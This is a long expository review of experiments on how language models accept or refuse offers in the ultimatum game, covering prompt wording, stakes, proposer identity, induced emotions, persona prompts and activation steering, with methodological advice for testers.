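*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studied 192 people playing a game in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game and taking the larger share of a growing pot. Live games ended at move 3.86 on average. When players stated only the point at which they would stop, games ended slightly but significantly later, at 4.00 (p = 0.044). When they stated a choice for every possible move, the average was again 3.86. Asking a model for its lowest acceptable offer resembles asking for a single stopping point, so it may be better to ask it to accept or refuse each offer in a list. However, the difference was small,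 and centipede players never have to respond to an insulting offer, which is where a live decision seems most likely to differ from a plan.

Testers can check whether a language model's stated minimums match its responses to actual offers. If 20 percent of its stated minimums are $20 or less, and 80 percent are $30 or less, it should accept about 20 percent of $20 offers and 80 percent of $30 offers. A large gap would mean that at least one of the two methods is a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

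Two studies of Llama-3.3-70B suggest that such gaps might be large. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked the model for the lowest share it would accept, with various stakes and types of player, and its average answer was 10 percent. Fan and colleagues varied the offer in a game with 100 tokens to divide, and the model began to accept at about 30. The gap is wider when the comparison is restricted to similar games. Araujo and Uhlig's regression implies a threshold of only about 4 percent when the sum is $100, the proposer is human and the model decides for itself.

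The studies differ in more than method, so their results do not establish that the model claims to accept almost anything and then refuses a quarter of the sum. Fan and colleagues name the ultimatum game in the prompt, describe it as an economic experiment, and state that the tokens "have real monetary value". Araujo and Uhlig do none of this, and they require the model to write a reason before it gives a number. Any of these differences could have moved the threshold. The gap between the two figures is a good reason not to put them in the same table, but it does not measure the effect of the method. To measure that, a tester would give one model the same text up to the final question, then ask for a threshold in a random half of the runs and a reply to an offer in the other half.

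### "Would accept" and "should accept"

Araujo and Uhlig ask what the model "would accept" when it plays for itself, but what the user "should accept" when it advises a person. Their comparison between AI and human responders therefore changes the verb as well as the responder. What someone would accept is a question about predicted behaviour, while what they should accept is a question of advice or moral judgement, and people can answer the two differently.

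Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, asked 176 people for the morally right minimum offer to accept, and 72 percent named half. In a separate game for real money, 575 people set the minimum they would accept, which averaged between 34 and 41 percent depending on the subgroup. This suggests that many people settle for less than they consider right. But different people answered the two questions, and the sum in the paid game was only 10 cents. The averages also do not prove a gap, because the average moral minimum would have been 36 percent if everyone who did not name half had named zero.

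Capraro also tested whether a wish to do the right thing makes people set high minimums. Participants chose between paying three people 13 cents each and paying them 15, 23 and 13 cents, a larger total split unequally. Some saw the equal option labelled as the nice choice, and others saw the unequal option labelled that way. Someone who mainly wants to do the right thing should follow the label. But under both labels, people who chose the equal option set higher minimums than those who chose the unequal one (41 against 35 percent, and 38 against 34 percent). Capraro concludes that a dislike of inequality drives refusals and that moral preferences play little part, although the design cannot separate this dislike from spite.

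If that is right, a "should" question measures a norm that people recognise but that has little effect on whether they refuse. Language models are trained on a lot of text about fairness, so they may be especially good at stating the norm. A tester can measure it by having the model rate how appropriate it is to refuse each offer, as Niszczota and Antoniou had people do. Comparing these ratings with an offer sweep would show whether the model refuses the offers it rates as appropriate to refuse.

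*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) suggests another check. In its theoretical model, players may give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Players who give this enough weight never offer less than they would accept themselves. A tester can ask an AI model, in separate conversations, how much it would offer and the lowest offer it would accept. If it would offer $10 but accept no less than $30, it is probably not applying the same moral rule to both roles.

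### Inconsistent and invalid answers

Some answers look inconsistent only because the model's choices are partly random. In the worked example, the model accepts $20 20 percent of the time and refuses $30 20 percent of the time. If the tester pairs one run at each offer, the model will accept the lower offer and refuse the higher one in 4 percent of the pairs. Acceptance rates are a better test of consistency. If the model had accepted 40 of 50 offers at $30 but only 25 of 50 at $40, the drop would be more than three times its standard error, which would be real evidence against a single threshold.

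Threshold answers can also be ambiguous. Araujo and Uhlig ask for a share between 0 and 1, so in a $10 game an answer of 0.1 should mean 10 percent, or $1, but a confused model could mean ten cents. If the model gives a reason, the tester can check whether it matches the threshold. If a model writes that any positive amount is better than nothing but gives a threshold of 0.5, it has probably made a mistake.

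Wang and colleagues count an answer as invalid if the model declines to choose, ignores the required format or gives an amount outside the allowed range. Researchers usually drop such answers and run the prompt again. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments and found a reported count of dropped answers in only four. Araujo and Uhlig also do not report a count.

Dropping invalid answers can make the acceptance rate misleading. Suppose that in 100 runs at $10, a model accepts 35 times, refuses 35 times and replies 30 times that an AI cannot take money. Among the valid answers, the acceptance rate is 50 percent. But if the model had been forced to choose in the other 30 runs, the rate could have been anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. A limit on answer length can cause a similar problem by cutting off long replies. If a model writes more when it is about to refuse, the tester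 will lose more refusals than acceptances.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a threshold should include the full prompt, with any system message and the order of the options, and the number of acceptances at every offer. Readers can then apply their own definition. For the worked example, with a few invented details, a sufficient description might be:

We tested the model (version and date given below) at temperature 1 with no persona. Each run was a new conversation with a different random seed, in which we made one offer out of $100 and asked for ACCEPT or REFUSE. The model accepted 0 of 50 offers at $10, 10 of 50 at $20, 40 of 50 at $30 and 50 of 50 at $40. We replaced six invalid replies, four at $10 and two at $20. We define the threshold as the offer at which a fitted logistic curve reaches 50 percent acceptance. The threshold was $25, with a 95 percent interval of about $23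 to $27 that covers only random variation between runs. Two other wordings of the prompt gave thresholds of $19 and $31.

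## What language models accept, and how stakes, opponents and wording change it

Few published thresholds are reported in this much detail. Many also come from models prompted to be greedy, generous or quick to anger, which makes it hard to separate the model's own behavior from the effect of the role. Thresholds from models without a persona are the natural baseline, and they range from almost nothing to nearly half of the sum.

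### An early test with named players

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran the game on five OpenAI models, all older than ChatGPT. Each prompt was a short story in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The story stopped after "Ms. Huang decides to", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the next word for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names.

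The largest model followed the human pattern closely, almost always accepting offers of half or more and rarely accepting $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, so their refusals are not evidence of a concern for fairness.

The players' names strongly affected the largest model's responses. When a woman offered a man $2, he accepted 60 percent of the time on average, but when the titles were swapped so that a man offered a woman $2, she accepted 20 percent of the time. Pairs of names also had consistent effects across offers, so a pair that was more likely than average to agree on $2 was also more likely to agree on $1, $3 or $4 (correlations above 0.9). Aher and colleagues connect the difference between men and women to the "chivalry hypothesis", which holds that men accept worse offers from women, but experiments with people have not found this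 consistently.

The models were predicting what a named person would do, not making their own choices. They may also have drawn on memorised results. The researchers wrote new variants of the paper's three other classic experiments to guard against this, but they used the ultimatum game in its standard form. The result is good evidence that the largest model had learned how people respond to low offers, but weak evidence about its own preferences.

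### Six models asked for their lowest share

Araujo and Uhlig left out the names and asked models for the lowest share they would accept. They gave each model 16 prompts, which combined four sums from $10 to $10,000, a human or AI proposer, and whether the model played for itself or advised a person. They began with 100 answers to each prompt but later reduced this to 50 because the answers varied little. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

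| Model | Usable answers | Average threshold | Implied envy weight α | Change per tenfold rise in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 795 | 0.23% | 0.002 | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,400 | 10.0% | 0.12 | +2.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,400 | 11.8% | 0.15 | −5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 710 | 16.5% | 0.25 | −6.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 597 | 36.3% | 1.3 | −4.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 1,365 | 46.7% | about 7 | none (+0.4, not significant) |

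(The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5 mini.)

GPT-5 mini's average minimum works out to about two cents out of $10, close to the textbook prediction for a responder who wants only money. Mistral 7B's average was nearly half, although its answers varied widely. Only Llama 3.2 3B's average falls within the range of average minimums from Capraro's paid game (34 to 41 percent), though a different human sample could easily give a different range.

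Llama 3.2 3B asked for 36.3 percent on average, but the amount depended heavily on who was playing. It asked for at least half in three of the four pairings of players. When it played for itself against another AI, it asked for only about 9 percent on average, according to the regression.

The uneven numbers of answers make this worse. With 50 answers to each of 16 prompts, every model should have 800, but Llama 3.2 3B has 597, and Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B have 1,400 each. If each pairing counted equally, the average for Llama 3.2 3B would be about 40 percent, so the pairing with low thresholds seems to be overrepresented. The error is modest here but could be larger for a model with no answers for a whole pairing, which seems to have happened with DeepSeek. The regressions for DeepSeek have no term for the case in which both players are people, as one would expect if one of the four pairings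 had produced no usable answers.

The prompts also never state that the players will meet only once, and some of the models' written explanations cite tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games. A high threshold in this experiment could therefore be partly strategic, aimed at getting better offers in later rounds. The low thresholds are easier to interpret, because the prospect of more rounds would have been an extra reason to reject low offers.

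These figures come from the 30 January 2026 version of the paper, which Araujo and Uhlig have since revised. In the new abstract, they still report that choices depend predictably on the sum and the players, but they describe proposers differently. They previously stressed how much money proposers gave away, and now add that the most generous offers reflect fear of a refusal.

That fear may help explain why all six models offered more on average than the minimum they would accept. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 percent and would accept 10 percent, while GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 percent and had a minimum near zero. The pattern could come from a model that applies a moral rule to both roles or from a cautious proposer playing only for money.

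### Larger sums

To see what the stake effects mean, it helps to work through one model. For DeepSeek, Araujo and Uhlig's simplest regression is:

threshold in percent = 23.68 − 6.62 × (log₁₀(sum in dollars) − 1)

The bracket is 0 for a sum of $10 and rises by 1 each time the sum grows tenfold.

| Sum | Bracket | Threshold as a share | Threshold in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 23.7% | $2.37 |
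| $100 | 1 | 17.1% | $17.06 |
| $1,000 | 2 | 10.4% | $104 |
| $10,000 | 3 | 3.8% | $382 |

As the sum grows, the language model's acceptance threshold falls as a share of the sum but rises in dollars. Between the first row and the last, the dollar threshold grows about 160-fold. It would grow a thousandfold if the threshold were a constant share, and not at all if it were a constant $2.37. To fit these thresholds, α in the Fehr-Schmidt model, which is supposed to be fixed, would have to fall from 0.45 to 0.04.

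The fitted line explains only a third of the variation in DeepSeek's answers (R² = 0.33). Its slope has a standard error of just 0.35 points, mostly because DeepSeek answered the same few prompts repeatedly. A different wording could give a different slope.

Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B also accepted smaller shares of larger sums. GPT-5 mini's threshold was already too low to fall. Llama 3.3 70B's threshold rose with the sum, and the most detailed regression shows that the rise came from a single pairing. When it played for itself against another AI, its threshold rose from 2.4 percent at $10 to 19 percent at $100, 36 percent at $1,000 and 53 percent at $10,000. In the other pairings it started at about 7 percent and fell. It is hard to see how a fairness preference could explain accepting 24 cents out of $10 from another AI but refusing half of $10,000 from the same proposer.

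*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), a later replication, found a more uniform pattern. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro with the same four sums, and thresholds fell significantly as the sum grew in all five. Gu calls this consistent with rational behaviour, but a responder who wants only money has the lowest possible threshold at every sum. A falling threshold fits better with a responder who weighs fairness against money and gives fairness less weight when there is more money to lose.

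People seem to make that trade-off. In the best-known test, published in 2011 and summarised by Polachek and colleagues, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game with 916 people in villages in Northeast India, where they could afford very high stakes. The sums ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Low offers are usually too rare to study, so the instructions encouraged proposers to make them. As the sums rose, responders became less likely to refuse low offers. A Taiwanese study from 2007 found the same. Later researchers have warned, however, that the Indian sample was too small to settle the question.

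The Indian experiment and Araujo and Uhlig's both increased the sum a thousandfold. Three of Araujo and Uhlig's six models moved in the same direction as the villagers, as did all five of Gu's. The sizes of the changes can't be compared closely, because the villagers gave up real wages and the models only named a share of a stated sum.

Stakes seem to affect a model's offers and its acceptance threshold separately, rather than through a single attitude to money. A model that generally treated fairness as less important at larger sums would be expected to lower both. Gemma's threshold fell by 5.8 points with each tenfold increase in the sum, but its offers rose by 5.7 points. Mistral's offers fell by 5.5 points, while its threshold hardly changed. Polachek and colleagues found something similar when they gave ten models the Indian instructions, with only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reducing its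 offers as the sums grew.

### Who makes the offer and who gets the money

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how thresholds change depending on who is playing. The first column of numbers below compares a human proposer with an AI proposer, and the second compares the model advising a person with the model playing for itself.

| Model | Human proposer | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +0.4 points | −0.4 points |
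| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.9 | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | +6.5 | −11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +12.8 | +29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.7 | −3.3 |

These figures are averages over the other conditions, and a linear fit can be badly wrong at the extremes. For DeepSeek, the regression behind this table starts at a threshold of 21.5 percent for $10 and falls by 5.55 points with each tenfold increase in stakes. If the model advises a person who faces an AI proposer, the predicted threshold at $10,000 is 21.5 − 16.7 − 11.4, or about −6.5 percent, which is impossible.

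Models differ on whether they demand more from a person or from an AI, while people mostly treat the two alike. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, or between different kinds of algorithm, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied a bargaining game with three rounds of alternating offers and found that people accepted unfair offers from an AI more readily if its earnings might benefit someone. Participants surveyed by Niszczota and Antoniou thought it equally appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model and from a human.

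In these human experiments, who receives the AI's money matters more than whether the proposer is an AI. Araujo and Uhlig tell the model only that "another artificial intelligence model" will make the offer. This leaves open whether the other AI works for a company or a user, or whether the money goes to no one. A tester comparing human and AI proposers should state where the proposer's share goes and keep it the same in both versions.

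The results for advice are harder to explain because the two studies' findings conflict. Five of Araujo and Uhlig's six models recommended a lower threshold to a person than they set for themselves. All five of Gu's models did the reverse, with thresholds 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person. Newer models may behave differently, but the switch from "would accept" to "should accept" is also a plausible cause. If Gu kept Araujo and Uhlig's prompts, part of the 11 to 26 points could reflect the stricter norm that "should" implies. Asking both questions in both conditions would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of answering for a person.

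Gu instead suggests that training on human feedback leads models to behave as if they were human. I would expect the opposite pattern from such a model, because it should seek about as much for itself as for a person. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned that people need money and programs don't. The sample size is also unclear, because five models, 16 prompts and ten repetitions make 800 answers, but Gu reports 8,532 for responders.

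### Inducing emotions before the offer

Sad people refuse unfair offers more often than happy or neutral people do, and disgust has a similar effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families in eight configurations, some of which reasoned before answering.

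The researchers induced the emotion in two ways. They either prompted the model to adopt a sad or disgusted state, which the prompt described, or steered it by changing its internal activations while it answered. The model then had to accept or reject unfair splits of sums between $5 and $15. They gave it all 47 whole-dollar offers below half, in several wordings, some of which told it to maximise its payoff.

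In most configurations, both sadness and disgust made refusals more common. In Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues examine most closely, both emotions shifted refusals in the same direction as in people. The main exception was Olmo3-7B Instruct, in which the shifts were weaker or went in the opposite direction. The paper reports each shift in standard deviations and does not give thresholds, so it doesn't show how many cents sadness adds to the smallest offer a model accepts.

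Tak and colleagues warn that the consistency may come from the training text, since the ultimatum game is widely studied and many texts describe how emotions affect play. That seems likely for the prompted emotions. When the prompt induced fear before a gamble, a model could reason that the user wanted it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid the gamble. Even mild fear then made it refuse every gamble. A model that rejects $3 because a prompt told it to be sad may likewise be following an instruction to act sad.

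The finding's fame cannot fully explain why the models reproduce it. The endowment effect, in which people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, is at least as well known, but all the models in the study did the opposite. Anger also made several models more generous towards people on welfare, whereas it makes humans less generous. It is unclear why the models reproduce this finding but not those.

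The experiment also included only offers below half. Without equal splits as a control, the results do not show whether a sad model is more likely to reject unfair splits in particular or offers of any kind.

### Do more capable models refuse less?

Araujo and Uhlig's results suggest that larger models accept lower offers. Of the five models whose size is public, the two smallest have by far the highest thresholds and the largest has the lowest. The rank correlation between size and threshold is −0.8, but with only five models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 13 percent of the time. The two Llama models fit the pattern, with thresholds of 36.3 percent for the small one and 10.0 percent for the large one. The $1 threshold that GPT-4o named in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also fits.

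Other results do not fit. In the same experiment, two small models named lower thresholds than people did, but the much larger DeepSeek-V3 did not. Llama 3.3 70B also rejected offers below about 30 percent when Fan and colleagues made it actual offers. Among the older models that Aher and colleagues tested, the ability to distinguish good offers from bad ones came with size, so the largest model refused low offers because it was more capable. Models may first learn how people respond to unfair offers and later learn, or start to prefer, the answer that earns more, but the evidence is too limited to be confident of this.

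Evidence is thinnest for the strongest models of 2026, for which a search found no published acceptance thresholds. Gu's study comes closest, but its abstract identifies products such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose underlying models can change from month to month. *BehaviorBench* includes Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in its main game tasks the models predict how people play, which doesn't show what offers they would accept themselves. A model can predict that a student will refuse $10 out of $100 and still accept the same offer. *BehaviorBench* also finds that general-purpose models predict the average human better than they reproduce the variety among humans.

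Results from other games give reasons to doubt a simple trend. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Between successive generations of small models, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while that of Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

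In Affonso's games, GPT-5 mini cooperated only 6.3 percent of the time, while the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini's willingness to accept two cents may therefore be peculiar to OpenAI's small models from that generation. If so, it is a poor guide to how stronger models respond.

Affonso's last-round results are the closest to a one-shot refusal, because a player who cooperates in the last round gives up points with nothing to gain later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Both are very capable models, so capability alone does not determine whether a model gives up a payoff when no rounds remain. These results do not show that Claude also refuses low offers, because punishing a stranger is a different act from being kind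 to one, and models that cooperated more did not demand systematically different shares when they bargained.

Behaviour can also change quickly within one developer's line of models. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, where players pass or take. In a version that splits the pot equally if nobody takes it, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third decision onwards. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have corrected GPT-5.1's tendency to please. A threshold measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

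If strong models do turn out to accept almost any offer, one explanation would be that they are reproducing the textbook answer. When the models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment aimed to maximise money, most of their written explanations used backward induction. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering usually maximise expected gains in gambles unless told otherwise. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models rarely copy results from the experimental literature, but their analysis does not rule out that models copy the theory.

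GPT-5 mini, at least, seems to allow for people refusing low offers, although it does not advise them to refuse. The regression puts its offers at about 7 percent to another AI and 18 percent to a person when it played for itself with $10. Yet it set a threshold near zero even when it advised a person who faced a human proposer.

Assistant training is another possible cause. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, and an agreeable responder might accept a bad deal to avoid conflict. Tak and colleagues found a similar lack of self-interest when Qwen3-4B priced household objects. It would sell them for $5.17 on average but would pay $7.89 for them, and the researchers suggest that training for helpfulness keeps it from asking for more. But researchers also use assistant training to explain very different results. Araujo and Uhlig blame it for offers of more than half, and Gu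 credits it with making offers more human. An explanation that fits excessive generosity, normal human behaviour and low thresholds equally well needs a direct test, such as playing the same game with a model before and after its assistant training.

The remaining possibility, that these models have no fairness preference, seems too simple for many of them. Most of those that Cook and colleagues tested gave away close to half as dictators. A model that did this and also had a low threshold would mind inequality when it favours the model and tolerate it when it favours someone else, which is the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people. One would expect roughly this from an assistant that puts others first, but the evidence for the two behaviours comes from different models and prompts, so a single model may not combine them.

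A tester could learn more by giving one capable model the free-reduction game described earlier. If the model accepts $20 in the ordinary game but removes $60 of the proposer's $80 when doing so is free, it dislikes the inequality, but not enough to give up $20 to remove it. If it leaves the $80 alone, it may be indifferent to the split or reluctant to harm anyone. A disguised version of the ordinary game would then show whether the model accepts $20 only when it recognises the textbook problem.

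## Persona prompts and internal steering

Researchers often give a model a character before it plays, either to simulate a particular kind of person or to test how stable its usual behaviour is. A persona prompt describes the character in words, for example by telling the model that it is selfish. Steering instead changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and choosing the next word. The responder's threshold seems unusually easy to move, since personas changed it more often than they changed any other decision Wang and colleagues tested.

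### A dark trait at five levels

In the largest of these experiments, Ferraz and colleagues collected about 204,000 responder decisions from 17 open models with roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters. They told each model to represent a person with a given level of the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. At level 1, the person rarely harms others and puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain. At level 5, the person ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy others' suffering.

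The model then read that Person X had proposed to keep €32 of €40 and give it €8. It had to accept or refuse and briefly justify its choice based on its personality. For every model, the researchers ran 1,000 separate conversations per level at a temperature of 0.2 and another 1,000 at 0.8, plus the same number without a persona.

Overall, the models accepted 80.4 percent of offers and the human responders in Hilbig and Thielmann's study accepted 81.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). But the models accepted 69 percent of offers at level 1, 92 percent at level 3 and 75 percent at level 5, whereas people accepted less often as their D scores rose. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted the human responders into five bands by D score, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest band to the highest.

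The human and model averages match only because of how many observations each level contributes. Acceptance in the lowest human band cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the highest band it was at most about 24 percent. The human average can still be 81 percent because few people score in the highest band. For the models, the researchers chose the mix by giving every level the same number of runs. If 80 percent of the runs had used level 3 and 10 percent each had used levels 1 and 5, the average would have been about 88 percent. Other mixes could have produced any average from 69 to 92 percent.

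A single trend line also hides the pattern. Ferraz and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, in which acceptance can only rise or fall steadily as D increases. In this regression, each additional standard deviation of D raised a model's odds of accepting by 20 percent, which suggests a weak upward trend. The models' acceptance actually rose by 23 points and then fell by 16.

The wording of the personas may explain this curve. The level 1 persona values fairness above personal gain, which is a reason to refuse a lopsided split. The level 5 persona may enjoy other people's suffering, which is a reason to refuse out of spite, although personal gain is a reason to accept. The level 3 description mentions maximising one's own utility, and the simplest way to do that is to take the €8. If this explanation is right, models at the two extremes refused for nearly opposite reasons. Sorting their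 written justifications by motive would be a first check.

The 80.4 percent probably also includes the runs without a persona, because five levels alone would give only 170,000 decisions. Those runs are hard to interpret because the responder prompt that Ferraz and colleagues print for them is a copy of the proposer's prompt, with a choice between offering €20 and offering €8. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if the models received that prompt, these runs are not evidence about refusals. The printed prompt would not be a neutral baseline even for proposers, because it instructs the model to consider only payoffs and the chance of acceptance, and to leave values out.

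The averages at each level also hide large differences between models. Five models accepted the €8 every time at every level, while Llama 2 Uncensored 7B accepted only 19.6 percent of the time overall. Five models accepted less than half the time at level 1. Only Qwen 2.5 started above half and fell below it, at level 4, a shift in the same direction as people's. Ferraz and colleagues also combined three measures into a 0-to-1 score for similarity to people. Llama 2 Uncensored scored 0.56 as a responder, even though people accepted about four times as often.

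Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 changed a model's acceptance rate by 4.9 points on average, although the rate for Llama 2 Uncensored changed by 27 points.

The responders faced only one offer, so the experiment does not show how far their thresholds moved, even for the five models that always accepted.

The same personas had a much larger effect on proposers, whose rate of equal offers fell from 91 percent at level 1 to 17 percent at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters more when incentives are ambiguous, and that a responder's incentives are clear. But human responders had equally clear incentives, and their personalities mattered a lot. A simpler explanation is that the proposer prompt ended with an example in which a player chose the equal split because of their low D score. The responder prompt contained no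 such example, so the models had to infer how a dark personality responds to a bad offer.

### Fair, greedy and selfless characters

Simpler personas avoid some of this ambiguity. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 was asked to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness". John had $10 and offered Jerry part of it, and GPT-4 completed a sentence that began "Jerry decides to". The researchers collected ten answers for each whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, then trained a small neural network to imitate each character.

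The ordinary Jerry refused offers below about 20 percent, and the fair Jerry refused unbalanced splits. Coletta and colleagues paired each of these networks with a proposer that learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible. The proposer settled on keeping $8 against the ordinary Jerry and about $5 against the fair Jerry, so one word about fairness raised the responder's share by about $3.

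A final split of 50–50 does not show whether the fair Jerry would also refuse more than half. A money-seeking proposer has no reason to offer $7, so it stops trying such offers. A responder in the Fehr-Schmidt model would always accept $7, and a model that refused it would be following the word "fair" more literally than most people do. Tests of a fairness persona should therefore include offers above half, because refusals of low offers could come from either a dislike of getting less than the other player or a rule of accepting only equal splits.

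In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, play as greedy, fair or selfless characters. They expected greedy responders to accept 60 percent or more of the sum, fair ones 50 percent, and selfless ones 40 percent or less. Under this literal reading, a fair or selfless responder acts in character when it refuses an offer that is too favourable to it.

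Yadav and colleagues chose these ranges, which they call human norms, from the general literature and did not ask people to play the characters. A model's closeness to the norms therefore measures how well it plays a stereotype.

The researchers ran 2,700 games with $10 to divide, ten for each combination of model, characters and style of reasoning. Some prompts asked the model to reason step by step, and others asked for theory-of-mind reasoning, in which the model first describes the beliefs, desires and intentions of itself, the other player or both. When the model described both players, the shares that responders accepted were about 25 cents closer to the expected ranges than with step-by-step reasoning. But after the researchers adjusted for runs that were not fully independent, most of the effects of reasoning style disappeared, while the effects of the characters largely remained.

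The models rarely chose a strategy that contradicted their character. Greedy proposers, for example, described their opening offer as greedy in 896 of 899 games. (Yadav and colleagues corrected their analysis of strategies in October 2026 because the original included combinations that never occurred.) Yet greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 percent of the sum on average, less than the 70 percent or more that the researchers expected them to claim. This left roughly 36 to 40 percent for responders, including greedy ones, who were supposed to hold out for 60.

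Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperation holds the models back from extreme roles. Bargaining could have the same effect, because players could continue after a refusal, for up to five rounds. Even two greedy players reached a deal 93.7 percent of the time. Refusals before the last round may therefore be strategic.

### Personas based on real people

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, compared language models' choices with human choices in one-shot games. They took data on 1,000 Americans from a survey in which participants made decisions for real money, and gave each person's results to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a persona. The full persona had 21 behavioural measures, including altruism, patience, risk aversion and dislike of having less than others, and a shorter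 version had six. The models then responded to 1,000 offers that people had made in a separate experiment. Each offer was a share of 100 coins worth ten cents each.

Without personas, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected more unfair offers, and acceptance rose more gradually with offer size, as it does among people. Kitadai and colleagues measured the gap between models and people with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another.

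| Model | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

(Distances for responders, multiplied by 100. Lower values are closer to people.)

The full personas reduced the distance by 69 percent for GPT-4o but only 24 percent for Gemini, which did better with six traits. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini may follow a long list of traits too literally and refuse offers too often.

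This is the best evidence that a persona can make a responder more human-like, but it has two weaknesses. First, several of the traits nearly specify the choice. A model can easily infer that someone who strongly dislikes having less and likes to punish unfair behaviour would refuse 20 coins. Second, the result shows that models can turn a description of a person into a plausible choice, which is useful for simulation but is not evidence of the model's own preferences.

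The comparison without personas was also bound to look unnatural, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, and a model with no persona then gives almost the same answer every time it sees the same offer. A thousand different personas restore variety, and their mixture of thresholds produces a gradual curve even if the individual choices are wrong. The experiment had no control with shuffled traits, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from variety alone. The researchers also could not check individual predictions, because the survey and the ultimatum game had different participants.

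### Pushing one model in both directions

Fan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how far a threshold can move. They tried several methods on Llama-3.3-70B, offering it between 10 and 90 tokens out of 100 in steps of 5. Without a persona, its threshold was about 30. With an altruistic persona, it accepted 10, the lowest offer they tested, so its threshold may have been below 10.

They also placed six worked examples before the game, each with a short chain of reasoning, and varied how many of the example players accepted. When all six refused, the threshold was about 40. It fell steadily as more of them accepted, to about 10 when all six did. The prompt included no instruction to be kind or strict, so examples alone can move a threshold by about 30 points.

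| Intervention | Threshold | Implied envy weight α |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30 | 0.75 |
| Altruistic persona | 10 or less | 0.125 or less |
| Six examples, all accepting | about 10 | 0.125 |
| Six examples, all refusing | about 40 | 2 |
| Steering with a probe, highest target | about 60 | none |

Fan and colleagues ran the examples on a separate copy of the model with somewhat different settings, so small differences between rows mean little. But α varied sixteenfold with six examples, far too much for the different setup to explain, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

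The strength of a persona is also hard to control. In a gambling task, Fan and colleagues told the same model that it was "barely" or "slightly" inclined to take risks. "Barely" had no effect, but "slightly" made the model choose a 50 percent chance of 20 to 25 tokens over a guaranteed 50. Without a persona, it chose the gamble only when the prize reached about 125. A tester who compares a "slightly fair" responder with a "very fair" one should therefore not assume that the adverbs mark equal steps.

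Steering allows finer control. Fan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on ultimatum games that the model had already played. They labelled each acceptance "high altruism" and each refusal "low altruism". The probe learned the direction in activation space that best separated the two, and the researchers then pushed the model along that direction as it answered:

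new activations = old activations + strength × direction

The researchers could set the threshold at chosen points between about 30 and 60 tokens by adjusting the steering strength. The same procedure shifted the threshold of a much smaller model, Qwen-2-7B, so the effect is not unique to Llama.

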